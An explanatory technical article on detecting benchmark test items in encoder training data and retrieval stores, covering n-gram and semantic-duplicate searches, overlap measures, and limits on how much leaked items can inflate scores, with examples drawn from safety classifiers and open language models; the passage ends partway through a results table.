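# Checking that benchmark items are absent from encoder training data and retrieval stores, and what out-of-distribution results mean for datasets without a training split

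## Where test items can leak into a system that encodes and retrieves

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as questions, prompts, queries or images, most of which have a correct answer. Developers run a system on the items and report a score, which is meant to estimate generalisation, the system's performance on inputs it did not learn from. If some test items were already in the data behind the system, the estimate will usually be too high, because a system can reproduce a stored answer without being able to work out a new one. Researchers call this data leakage, contamination or train-test overlap. Item overlap means that a test item, or something equivalent to it, is in a system's training data or in a collection that the system searches while it answers.

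Many systems use both an encoder and a retrieval store. The encoder turns a text or image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. The retrieval store holds documents or labelled examples, and the system looks up the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's. Different people often build these parts at different times from different data, so test items can enter the system in several ways.

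### Training, validation and test splits

The usual safeguard is to divide a dataset, before training starts, into three splits that share no examples. A learning algorithm uses the training split to adjust the model's weights. The developer uses the validation split (or development set) to compare versions of the model and pick settings, such as how many entries to retrieve, and sets the test split aside for the final score.

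Google's *Datasets*, a page from the company's machine-learning course, uses an imaginary spam filter to show how test items can leak into training data. The filter reaches 99% precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) on both the training and test data, which is suspiciously good. The database held several copies of the same spam emails, and nobody removed the duplicates before splitting the data 80–20, so the filter had trained on part of its own test.

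Test data can also leak through the developer. Someone who looks at the test score, changes a setting and tests again is fitting the setting to the test items, even though no item has entered the weights. That is why validation splits exist, and why *Dataset splitting*, a page of course guidance from the University of Cambridge, recommends using the test data only once if possible.

Test items can also leak through training examples that are related but not identical to them. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) count it as leakage when different observations of one patient are in both the training and test sets and the scientific claim is about new patients.

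### One query, from vector to answer

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, describe about the simplest system of this kind. It is a filter that sits in front of a language model and blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. The store, which they call a codebook, holds 13,811 unsafe English prompts from the training split of a public safety dataset. When a query $x$ arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector $f(x)$ of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. The filter compares this vector with every stored vector $c$ in the codebook $C$ and keeps the best match:

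$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^{\top} c$$

For vectors of length 1, the product $f(x)^{\top} c$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The filter blocks the query if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise passes it to the language model.

Most systems end with a more elaborate step. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a content-moderation system from Meta in which a language model makes the decision. Each entry in the system's library contains a prompt, its label (safe or unsafe), its vector and a short explanation written by another language model. For each query, a nearest-neighbour search returns the two closest safe entries and the two closest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8b then takes the query and the four entries as input and outputs a single token.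 The system's score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe".

### Where an item can enter

**Encoder pretraining.** Both teams took an existing encoder, so they inherited whatever text its makers had collected, however carefully the teams split their own data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways test data get into language models' training data. Benchmark designers post test sets on public sites, where crawlers collect them. Designers also build test items from material that is already public, such as the Wikipedia text used in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Evaluators type test items into commercial models, whose providers may keep the inputs and train on them later. The first two also apply to encoders trained on web text. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models*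 (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this overlap with earlier language research, where training and test data were easy to keep apart.

At this stage, the encoder typically learns by predicting missing words. A benchmark item in the training data therefore affects how the encoder represents that text, but the data does not necessarily include the item's answer.

**Encoder fine-tuning.** Developers train an encoder for search on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. Training moves the two vectors of a pair closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The correct answers in a retrieval benchmark are pairs of this kind. If a test question and its passage were among the training pairs, the encoder has already been trained to place their vectors close together.

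Test items can leak into the retrieval store. Suppose a test prompt is also an entry in the codebook of Alanova and colleagues. The encoder gives identical texts identical vectors, and the dot product of a length-1 vector with itself is 1, the highest similarity possible, so the filter will block that prompt at any threshold. This would happen even if the encoder assigned vectors at random, as long as it always gave the same text the same vector, so a correct answer on such an item is no evidence about the encoder.

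One advantage of a store over weights is that its owner can read it and delete entries. But its contents also change. Chen and colleagues advertise that their library can take in new examples within minutes to hours, without retraining. A check that found no test items in January doesn't cover examples added since.

**The data behind the final classifier.** The Llama model in Class-RAG was pretrained on text that Meta chose, then fine-tuned on 61,128 training prompts from the CoPro dataset. Test items could be in either. The jailbreak filter has no trained classifier, but Alanova and colleagues chose its threshold using validation data held out from the same training split that the codebook came from.

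The classifier's training can also make overlap between the test set and the store more damaging. Class-RAG's standard library consists of 7,050 prompts from the CoPro training split, and the developers retrieve neighbours from that library for every training prompt. Roughly one training prompt in nine is therefore also a library entry. Unless the retrieval step leaves out exact self-matches, the classifier will often see a training prompt's own label among the retrieved examples and will learn to copy the closest label. A classifier that does this gains the most if test items are later added to the store.

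### The question alone, or the question with its answer

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. A test question that appears in the training data without its answer may not meet this definition, since it may give no signal for the label.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which examines a large web corpus for training language models, distinguishes test inputs that appear in the corpus with their labels from those that appear without them. If the label is also present, a model can copy the target text instead of doing the task, so the test set is no longer suitable for measuring performance. Inputs without labels are a milder problem, and some researchers even recommend further pretraining on a task's unlabelled training texts before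 training a classifier. However, prior exposure to the inputs could still make results misleading in evaluations meant to show how a model performs with few or no examples of a task.

It is often hard to establish afterwards whether a test question leaked alone or with its answer. For question-and-answer benchmarks, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, checks only the question, because a question is usually long enough to identify the item, while the answer may be a single letter or number that appears in many unrelated texts. A match on the question therefore doesn't show whether the answer appeared next to it. Test items can also leak in different wording. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) includes work that counts a reworded or translated test item as contamination.

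With a store of labelled examples, the distinction mostly disappears. Retrieval gives the classifier the label along with the text, so an overlapping entry supplies the answer without the classifier having to remember it. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) argues that a language model given selected labelled examples behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the labels of the closest examples. If that is right, a test item in the store adds a vote for its own correct label. Deleting the label column from the jailbreak codebook would not help, because every entry there is unsafe and an item's presence reveals its label.

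Stores of worked solutions raise a subtler difficulty. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) retrieves solved mathematics problems to help a model reason, and its authors tested for answer copying by comparing the final answer of the top retrieved problem with that of the test problem. In one of their examples, the test problem asks for the coefficient $d$ of $\sin x$ when $\sin^7 x$ is written as a sum of sines of multiples of $x$. The answer is 35/64. The retrieved problem expands $\cos^7\theta$ in the same way and asks for the sum of the squares of its coefficients, so the final answers differ, and the authors treat the pair as sharing a technique only. But the expansion is

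$$\cos^7\theta = \tfrac{1}{64}\left(35\cos\theta + 21\cos 3\theta + 7\cos 5\theta + \cos 7\theta\right)$$

and its first coefficient is 35/64. A worked solution that lists the coefficients would show the test answer on its way to a different one. Comparing final answers cannot catch this.

A common precaution is to remove from the store any text that also occurs in the test data. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, does this with its pool of labelled examples. For texts from political manifestos, it also tests a stricter rule that excludes every example from the same manifesto as the query. This guards against leakage between related items, a concern that also arises with two observations of one patient.

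### Out-of-distribution, zero-shot and test-only

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source or process than the data a system trained on. *OODBench* (2026) distinguishes semantic shift, where the labels change, from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the labels stay the same. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) also treats test data as OOD when they look like the training data on the surface but differ substantially in corpus, task format, language or style.

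"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is relative to a reference distribution, and papers do not always use the same one. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes two question-answering benchmarks as OOD relative to the mathematics, code and instruction-following data of one late round of training. That claim is legitimate for the late round, but it does not establish what the underlying models saw in pretraining. For models with web-scale pretraining, it may be hard to name anything that is certainly outside the distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by working at a small scale. It trains a model only on machine-written children's stories, which were expected to contain no typos, and then adds typos to the test inputs.

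Zero-shot means that a system takes a test without having trained on that dataset. This is a different claim from out-of-distribution, but people tend to conflate the two. For example, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, recommends measuring "zero-shot generalization" when the test distribution is entirely unknown.

Suppose a spam filter was trained on one company's 2024 email and has the same emails in its store. If another team publishes a fresh sample of that company's 2024 email as a new benchmark, the filter's score on it is zero-shot because the filter wasn't trained on that dataset, but the benchmark isn't OOD because the emails come from the same source. If the original dataset has a test split of email from 2026, after spammers changed their methods, a test on that split is OOD but not zero-shot, because the filter was trained on the dataset's training split. If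 the benchmark consists of spam text messages, and an engineer has copied all of them into the store with their labels, the test is still literally zero-shot because no weights changed, and it is OOD relative to the training data because text messages are not email. But the score is worthless, because the filter can look up every answer.

A test-only dataset is one released without a training split. Such datasets have become common because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, evaluation designers used to specify both the training and the test data, but now they supply only the test data and model developers choose their own training data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that evaluators therefore neither know nor control what a model saw before the test.

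There are probably further reasons why safety and robustness benchmarks lack a training split. A robustness benchmark tests how a system copes with a change it was not prepared for, and a training split would let developers prepare it for that change. Safety sets can also be small. JailbreakBench, one of the four test sets in the jailbreak-filter study, has 200 prompts, and each one used for training would leave one fewer for testing.

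Items from a dataset without a training split can still end up in training data or a retrieval store, because they may be on the web and users can split the dataset themselves. Chen and colleagues split two such prompt collections, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, into 30% validation and 70% test, and built a second retrieval library from the validation prompts. They describe both datasets as external and I2P++ as out-of-distribution, but suspect that Unsafe Diffusion resembles the CoPro training data.

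Interpreting any such score therefore requires knowing whether the test item is absent from every part of the system and whether its distribution is new to the system. Kapoor and Narayanan list these errors separately, placing duplicates under poor separation of training and test data and giving a test set from the wrong distribution its own heading. Both questions apply to Class-RAG with its second library. If the 30/70 division left no duplicates, the test prompts are absent from that library, but it is full of prompts from the same two sources.

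## Searching the data for matching text

When auditors can read the training data or the retrieval store, the most direct check is to search it for the text of the test items. The same program can search a web crawl, an encoder's training pairs or the entries of a store, because it only compares text. Exact copies are easy to find, but auditors also have to decide how much shared text counts as a copy. A web page may quote a test question with one word changed or in the middle of a long discussion, and a short question may appear on a page by coincidence.

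*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, decon, in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the training data along with the models.

### From raw text to a score

An audit first puts all the text into a common form, usually by lower-casing it and stripping punctuation, so that differences in case or punctuation don't prevent a match. decon also splits each test item into a question and, where the benchmark supplies them, an answer and a passage. One example in its documentation has a short passage about the Eiffel Tower, the question "What year was the Eiffel Tower constructed?" and the answer "1889".

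The program then cuts the text into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A text of $L$ words has $L - n + 1$ n-grams. The Eiffel Tower question has seven words, so it has three 5-grams: "what year was the eiffel", "year was the eiffel tower" and "was the eiffel tower constructed".

The program decon builds an inverted index, a lookup table that lists the test items containing each n-gram. It indexes the test items because they are far smaller than the training data, so the table fits in memory. Most n-grams in a training document appear in no test item, so most lookups fail immediately and the scan takes little compute.

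To save more time, decon looks up each training document's n-grams only at regular intervals. If it uses 5-grams and moves five tokens at a time, any copied run of nine or more tokens contains a 5-gram that it looks up. Some n-grams (presumably phrases like "which of the following is") are so common in benchmarks that matching one is weak evidence of copying. When decon matches one of these, it moves forward one token at a time until it finds a rarer match or no match.

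After a hit, decon looks up the neighbouring n-grams one by one in both directions and compares them with every test item that contains the matching n-gram. An item gets a miss for each neighbour it lacks, and decon drops it at 11 misses. One changed token changes every n-gram that contains it, which causes five misses with 5-grams. So decon can follow a copy past two isolated changes but will usually stop at the third.

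It then scores the stretch of text it has found. Let $U_e$ be the distinct n-grams of the test question and $U_t$ those of the matching stretch in the training document. The score is

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

where idf, the inverse document frequency, is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams. $O$ is 1 if the training document contains the whole question and 0 if they share nothing.

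decon scores the answer and passage in a similar way and combines the parts. For an item with a question and an answer, the default weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If there is also a passage, they are 0.7 for the question, 0.2 for the answer and 0.1 for the passage. The passage counts for so little because it often comes from a reference work, which a training corpus may contain for reasons that have nothing to do with the benchmark. decon also shifts weight away from short questions, and it marks down short items unless they match perfectly.

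Finally, the auditor picks a threshold and removes or reports the documents that exceed it. Ai2's *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the page for the tool's Python package, uses 5-grams and a threshold of 0.8 as example settings. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) ran a modified decon on the training data for six open language models and removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. At the default weights, a document that copies a full question without the answer scores 0.75, so it would stay in, although adjustments for length can change that score. An auditor worried about exposure to the questions alone would need a lower threshold.

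### Dividing by the right text

Auditors commonly use three measures of overlap, which can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of texts. Let $A$ be the set of distinct n-grams in the test item and $B$ the set in the other text. Jaccard similarity divides the shared n-grams by all those found in either text, and containment divides them by the test item's n-grams only:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad C(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

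The third measure, the longest common substring, is the longest unbroken run of words (or characters) that occurs in both texts.

Suppose a 40-word test question appears verbatim in a 256-word passage, and no 13-gram occurs twice. The question has $40 - 13 + 1 = 28$ 13-grams and the passage has 244. The passage contains all 28, so containment is $28/28 = 1.0$, but Jaccard similarity is only $28/244$, or about 0.11. A filter that compares whole passages with test items and removes those with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 would keep this passage. In a passage of this length, a verbatim question would need about 208 words to reach 0.8.

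Jaccard similarity works well for finding near-duplicates among documents of similar length, and developers often have such a filter running already. It is the wrong tool for finding a short text inside a long one. A filter that uses containment has no trouble with the passage above, but it does become sensitive to edits. Suppose the copy differs from the question in one word, the twentieth:

| Measure | Verbatim copy | Copy with word 20 changed |
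|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, 13-grams | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Containment, 13-grams | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Containment, 5-grams | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Longest common substring | 40 words | 20 words |

With a threshold of 0.8 on containment, a filter using 5-grams still catches the edited copy and one using 13-grams misses it.

decon's score $O$ is a weighted form of containment. It divides by the test item's n-grams alone, so the length of the training document makes no difference.

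Containment has the opposite weakness on short items, which can get a perfect score even if the benchmark never leaked. All three 5-grams of the Eiffel Tower question could easily appear on a travel website. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, had this problem when they audited their own safety classifier, a small model that labels Russian and English text as safe or unsafe. Their main scan accepted only exact matches for short items. When they reran it with n-gram matching for items as short as five words, eleven items from one test set, all stock greetings or "lorem ipsum" filler, reached a containment of 0.7 or more.

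### Longer or shorter n-grams

Short n-grams often still match after a text is edited, but unrelated texts also share them by chance. Oblakov and colleagues first filtered their training candidates by runs of four characters, which removed 92–96% of the rows. They then switched to runs of three words. Long n-grams rarely match by chance, but light editing can stop them from matching a copy. For example, changing every thirteenth word of the copy leaves no 13-gram intact.

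Developers search for matching sequences of quite different lengths. To require a longer overlap, the K2 Team raised decon's default for questions from 5 tokens to 8. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the documentation for a similar tool, gives a default maximum of 13.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, measured overlap at n = 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 13 rather than at a single length. Their model, Tri-Guard, reviews each step an AI agent plans and returns an instruction to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. They compared Tri-Guard's fine-tuning data with six groups of text from the two benchmarks they test it on, including task descriptions and tool specifications. Short n-grams overlap noticeably, mostly because all English text shares common words. The average overlap falls sharply as n grows, and it is 0% in all six groups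 at n = 10 and 13.

Sun and colleagues conclude that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation and not memorisation. The curves are weak support for this because the team took its training tasks from existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 merge and rewrite them before training. If a test task had been among the originals, the rewriting could easily have broken up every run of ten words. The sources of the training tasks are better support, since the team used four benchmarks other than the two in the test, though the benchmarks could still share material with one another.

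Translation hides overlap even more thoroughly. Oblakov and colleagues test their classifier on Russian and English translations of the same 4,417 prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. The scan matched 27.1% of the Russian set to the training data but only 0.07% of the English set. The low figure means only that the scan found almost no English text in the corpus close enough to the items to count as a match. As the team points out, it doesn't make the English items independent of training.

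The K2 Team likewise warns that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Consistent with this, about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches above the threshold scored 0.95 or higher, so most of what it removed was close to an exact copy. The scores don't show whether lightly edited copies are rare or the search misses most of them. Counting the semantic duplicates that text filters miss requires comparing meaning.

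### What a clean result covers

A search may return nothing because it is faulty. The first version of decon failed to remove SQuAD v2 items because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, which, like SQuAD v2, is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and whose items are short questions about a passage. Ettinger and colleagues fixed this by scoring the question, answer and passage separately and searching mainly for the question. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they began matching the full text of the answer instead of its letter.

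An auditor can guard against such failures with a positive control, planting known copies in the data and checking that the search finds them. Oblakov and colleagues put test items back into the data and got a containment of 1.000. When they shortened the copies by 20%, containment was still at least 0.70 in every test set. Planting a few SQuAD questions would probably have exposed decon's error on the first run.

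Even a working search covers only the data and benchmarks that the developers include. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on the late stages of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly then. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, these stages supply about 150 billion of roughly 6 trillion training tokens, so a clean result there leaves the other 5.9 trillion unchecked.

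The K2 Team scanned all of its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Someone who tests these models on any other benchmark can't rely on the clean-up and would have to search the data again, which is possible where the developers publish it.

Searches also differ in which benchmark splits they cover. Ettinger and colleagues screened every split of each benchmark because they evaluate on training examples from some benchmarks to get a larger sample. The K2 Team counted only test-split matches for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. Training examples from both could therefore remain in its data, so a GSM8K score for one of its models may not be zero-shot even if no test items leaked.

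Developers also inherit leaks by reusing other people's datasets. Much of the overlap that Ettinger and colleagues found was in existing collections such as Flan, whose makers built training examples by inserting benchmark items into templates. In many cases, the collection contained a benchmark's complete validation or test split, with the fields copied exactly and fixed phrases between them.

A developer's claim to have "decontaminated" training data therefore means little without the matching rule. Oblakov and colleagues screened their training data against Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset, while building the corpus. Yet the audit after training found 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 test prompts there, including 176 verbatim copies with real content. In the stage that supplied most of the corpus, the team had deleted only exact matches of whole messages at least 40 characters long and had flagged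 near matches without removing them. They had tried a stricter rule, but it removed too many of the harmless Russian examples they had paired with harmful ones on the same topic.

### Documents, matches and test items

Audits are hard to compare because they use different denominators. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran decon on about 62 million documents for training language models and found 243 that overlapped with nine benchmarks. They call this rate, about four documents per million, negligible relative to the size of the corpus. But the effect on a test score depends on how much of the test leaked, and a single document can contain many test items.

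Those 243 documents account for 517 "contaminated evaluation instances". MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, contributes 322 of these, from 117 documents. The MMLU test split has 14,042 questions, so if all 322 instances are different test questions, 2.3% of the test was in the data.

The matched instances may not all be different. Gowtham and colleagues describe the documents as unique but not the instances, so a question that appears in three documents may count three times. The K2 Team states that each of its matches is a pair of one document and one test item. It reports 5,218 matches with the GSM8K test split, which has only 1,319 questions, so some questions were counted more than once. The 2.3% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of MMLU questions with a match. An audit meant to support a test score should report the share of test items with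 at least one match.

Removing the 243 documents also leaves the rest of the corpus as similar to the benchmarks as before. One of the two classifiers that select documents for FLUX was trained on examples that an encoder places near the benchmarks' training splits. The benchmarks are therefore hardly out-of-distribution for a model trained on FLUX, even if the test items are gone, because its text was chosen partly for its resemblance to them.

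### How far leaked items can raise a score

Once the share of leaked items is known, there is a simple limit on the damage. Suppose that a share $c$ of the test items leaked, that the system would answer a share $a$ of all items correctly without the leak, and that the leaked items are about as hard as the others. In the worst case, the system gets every leaked item right. Its score is then $(1-c)a + c$, and the rise is

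$$(1-c)a + c - a = c(1-a)$$

A leaked item can raise the score only if the system would otherwise have got it wrong. The rise can be larger if the leaked items are harder than the rest, but never more than $c$. This limit applies to scores that are a share of correct answers, such as accuracy or recall, and assumes that seeing the leaked items doesn't help with the others.

For MMLU in the FLUX corpus, $c$ is at most 0.023 and the trained model's accuracy is about 0.32, so leaving the matching documents in could have raised accuracy by at most $0.023 \times 0.68$, or about 1.6 percentage points. The gain would probably be far smaller for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a question once among 60 billion tokens. But Gowtham and colleagues report a lead of only 0.16 points over the best competing dataset on MMLU, a tenth of the 1.6-point limit, so the matching documents are worth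 removing even though they are only four in a million.

The alternative is to drop the matching items and recompute the score, as Oblakov and colleagues did for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Two of the scores below are recall, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier flags. The others are F1, which combines recall with precision.

| Test set | Items matching the training data | Score with and without matches |
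|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Recall 0.999; changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.8229; 0.8230 without exact matches, 0.809 at the strictest cut |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall 0.806; 0.784 without the affected category |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |

The safety benchmark S-Eval is an example of this limit. All the overlap in its attack set is in one category of jailbreaks, whose standard wording occurs verbatim in the training data. Without that category, 9,000 attacks remain, and recall on them is 0.784. With $c = 0.10$ and $a = 0.784$, the limit is $0.10 \times 0.216 = 0.0216$. The actual difference is 0.022, which equals the limit after rounding, because the classifier caught 99.6% of the attacks in the affected category.

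That does not prove the leak caused the difference. This kind of jailbreak may be easy to spot even without the leak, and dropping it changes the mix of attacks in the test. Separating the two explanations would require retraining the classifier without the leaked wording.

The 21.3% overlap on Aegis-2.0 had very little effect on F1. Removing the 199 exact matches left F1 almost unchanged, and removing every prompt with 50% containment or more lowered it by 0.014. The classifier apparently did about as well on prompts it had not seen. However, Oblakov and colleagues could rescore only their own model, so its ranking against other companies' classifiers is not adjusted for overlap.

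On the Russian prompt injections, the classifier missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so recall stays near 0.999 whichever items one removes. By the formula above, the leak can have added almost nothing. The paper still rightly warns against treating 0.999 as an independent estimate of generalisation. The benchmark's source repository was used for training, and the attacks left after removing the matches come from that same repository and may share its style and tricks.

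A test that takes more compute is to train the model twice. Ettinger and colleagues compared two training runs of 100 billion tokens each, one on the cleaned data and one on the data with the matches left in. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva were substantially higher with the matches. But the team had screened every split, so cleaning also removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples. Part of the difference in scores may come from losing these examples of the task rather than from removing memorised test answers.

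Other benchmarks showed no inflation. On a set of LeetCode programming problems the model scored close to zero either way, and on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD it was already near the maximum. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after training on the cleaned data. The developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same effect and thought it happened because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test and taught the model the wrong format.

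## Searching the data for matching meaning

MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' programming exercises, asks for a Python function that finds the volume of a sphere. The pretraining data of Olmo 3 contain a short C function that does the same job, as Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). The two texts share almost no wording, so a text filter would miss the match, but a model that learned from the C function has already met the problem. (The C function has a bug, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. In Python the same expression gives the right answer.)

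A text like this, which poses or solves the same problem as a test item in different words, is a semantic duplicate. It matters a great deal how much the problem can differ before the text stops counting as a duplicate.

### Retrieve, then judge

Auditors look for semantic duplicates in two stages. First, they split the data into chunks, use an encoder to turn every chunk and test item into a vector, and keep the chunks with the highest cosine similarity to each item. Then a person or a language model reads each shortlisted pair and decides whether it is a true duplicate. Reading a large corpus this carefully would be impractical, so the encoder first narrows it to perhaps a hundred pairs per item.

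*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) applied this method to CIFAR, a benchmark of small photographs, with people sorting the pairs by hand. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) used it to find reworded test items in training text, with a language model judging the pairs.

Cosine similarity alone can't show that a benchmark item appears in the training data, because an encoder may place two inputs close together for many reasons. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in SLAKE-En, a set of questions about medical scans, with 1.85 million figures from medical articles. With one encoder, 19.8% of the test images had an extremely close neighbour among the figures, and with a stricter encoder, 4.2% did. They then inspected all 20 images flagged with the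 stricter encoder. The matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one ambiguous case.

Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. *FineVision* (2025), a training dataset of images and text, uses a threshold of 0.95, chosen by manual tuning. Charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above it, while some duplicate hand drawings scored just below. For programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues found that under 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were real duplicates, compared with 60–85% of pairs above 0.8. Deleting everything above 0.8 would remove some harmless texts and still leave duplicates behind.

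*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two language models, describes how the developers used this method in production to compare their post-training data with 30 benchmarks. They shortlisted pairs of training samples and test questions by shared n-grams and by the cosine similarity between 512-byte pieces of text, so that they could detect a test question inside a long document. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled each pair and rated from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the training sample would give. The developers removed 20,671 samples. These made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the test questions. Some were mathematics problems translated into Chinese and altered to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer.

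The developers also measured how often their judge failed to detect disguised test questions. They disguised the questions in 13 ways, from random typing errors to translation, and mixed them with real questions from other benchmarks on the same subjects. The judge detected 87.5% of the disguised questions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 harmless pairs. On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap alone detected 26.3% and cosine similarity alone 61.2%. The full search detected nearly all the paraphrases but only 65–74% of the questions that another model had rewritten in more general terms.

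Those two figures measure the judge alone. In production, the judge receives only a shortlist of at most 24 samples per test question, so it can't detect duplicates left off that list. The recall of the whole search on real data is therefore probably lower.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item and each of five datasets, they took 100 texts from the top 0.1% by cosine similarity, either the nearest or a random sample. Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged.

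Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its nearest 100 texts per dataset, and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, did too. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their nearest neighbour, so auditors have to look well down the list to find them. The team found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries.

The search also found exact copies of test items, which a text filter should have caught. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ettinger and colleagues had reported a score. They have since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic accuracy rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. They may be right, but by the formula in the previous section, memorising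 half of the test could have added up to $0.495 \times 0.716$, or about 35 percentage points. The model gained only 4.5, and some of that could come from ordinary improvement in reasoning.

The team ran several published text filters on the pairs of semantic duplicates it had confirmed. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These rates may slightly understate what the filters can catch, since the Olmo team had already cleaned its data and may have deleted the easiest cases. But the remaining duplicates are the ones that affect the model, and filters of this kind leave almost all of them in place.

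**How often the judge is wrong.** Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training text posed a broader problem that includes the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. The team concludes that its prevalence figures are lower bounds.

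That conclusion is safer for CodeForces than for MBPP. On MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as unrelated, though this figure is rough because it comes from 20 pairs judged ten times each. At that error rate, a problem with 100 unrelated neighbours would have a $1 - 0.955^{100}$, or 99%, chance of at least one false flag, so a benchmark with no duplicates could score close to 100%. The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should remove many false flags, although the team doesn't give a separate error rate for it. About 40% of the sampled MBPP matches counted as duplicates, roughly nine times what false flags alone would produce.

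Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. The training problem can be more general than the test item. For example, one MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Their pipeline matched it to the standard exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both, but the solver must first notice that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1.

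Such pairs are common. When the team sorted 2,350 confirmed pairs by type, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs used the same algorithm for a different problem statement. Restatements, paraphrases and translations (into another human or programming language) made up only about 27% and 30%, respectively. Someone who learns an algorithm from one exercise and recognises that it fits another has generalised, at least a little. A model can hardly learn to program without seeing how to pick out the even numbers in a list, another MBPP item. The 100% figure therefore reflects both how elementary MBPP is and what Olmo 3's data contains.

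### Training on the duplicates

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues also trained on them. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from that half (seen), on those from the other half (unseen), and on a related control benchmark. For comparison, they fine-tuned on the texts from Olmo 3's data that were most similar to the test items without being duplicates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate or comparison text.

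| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies, seen half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies, unseen half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
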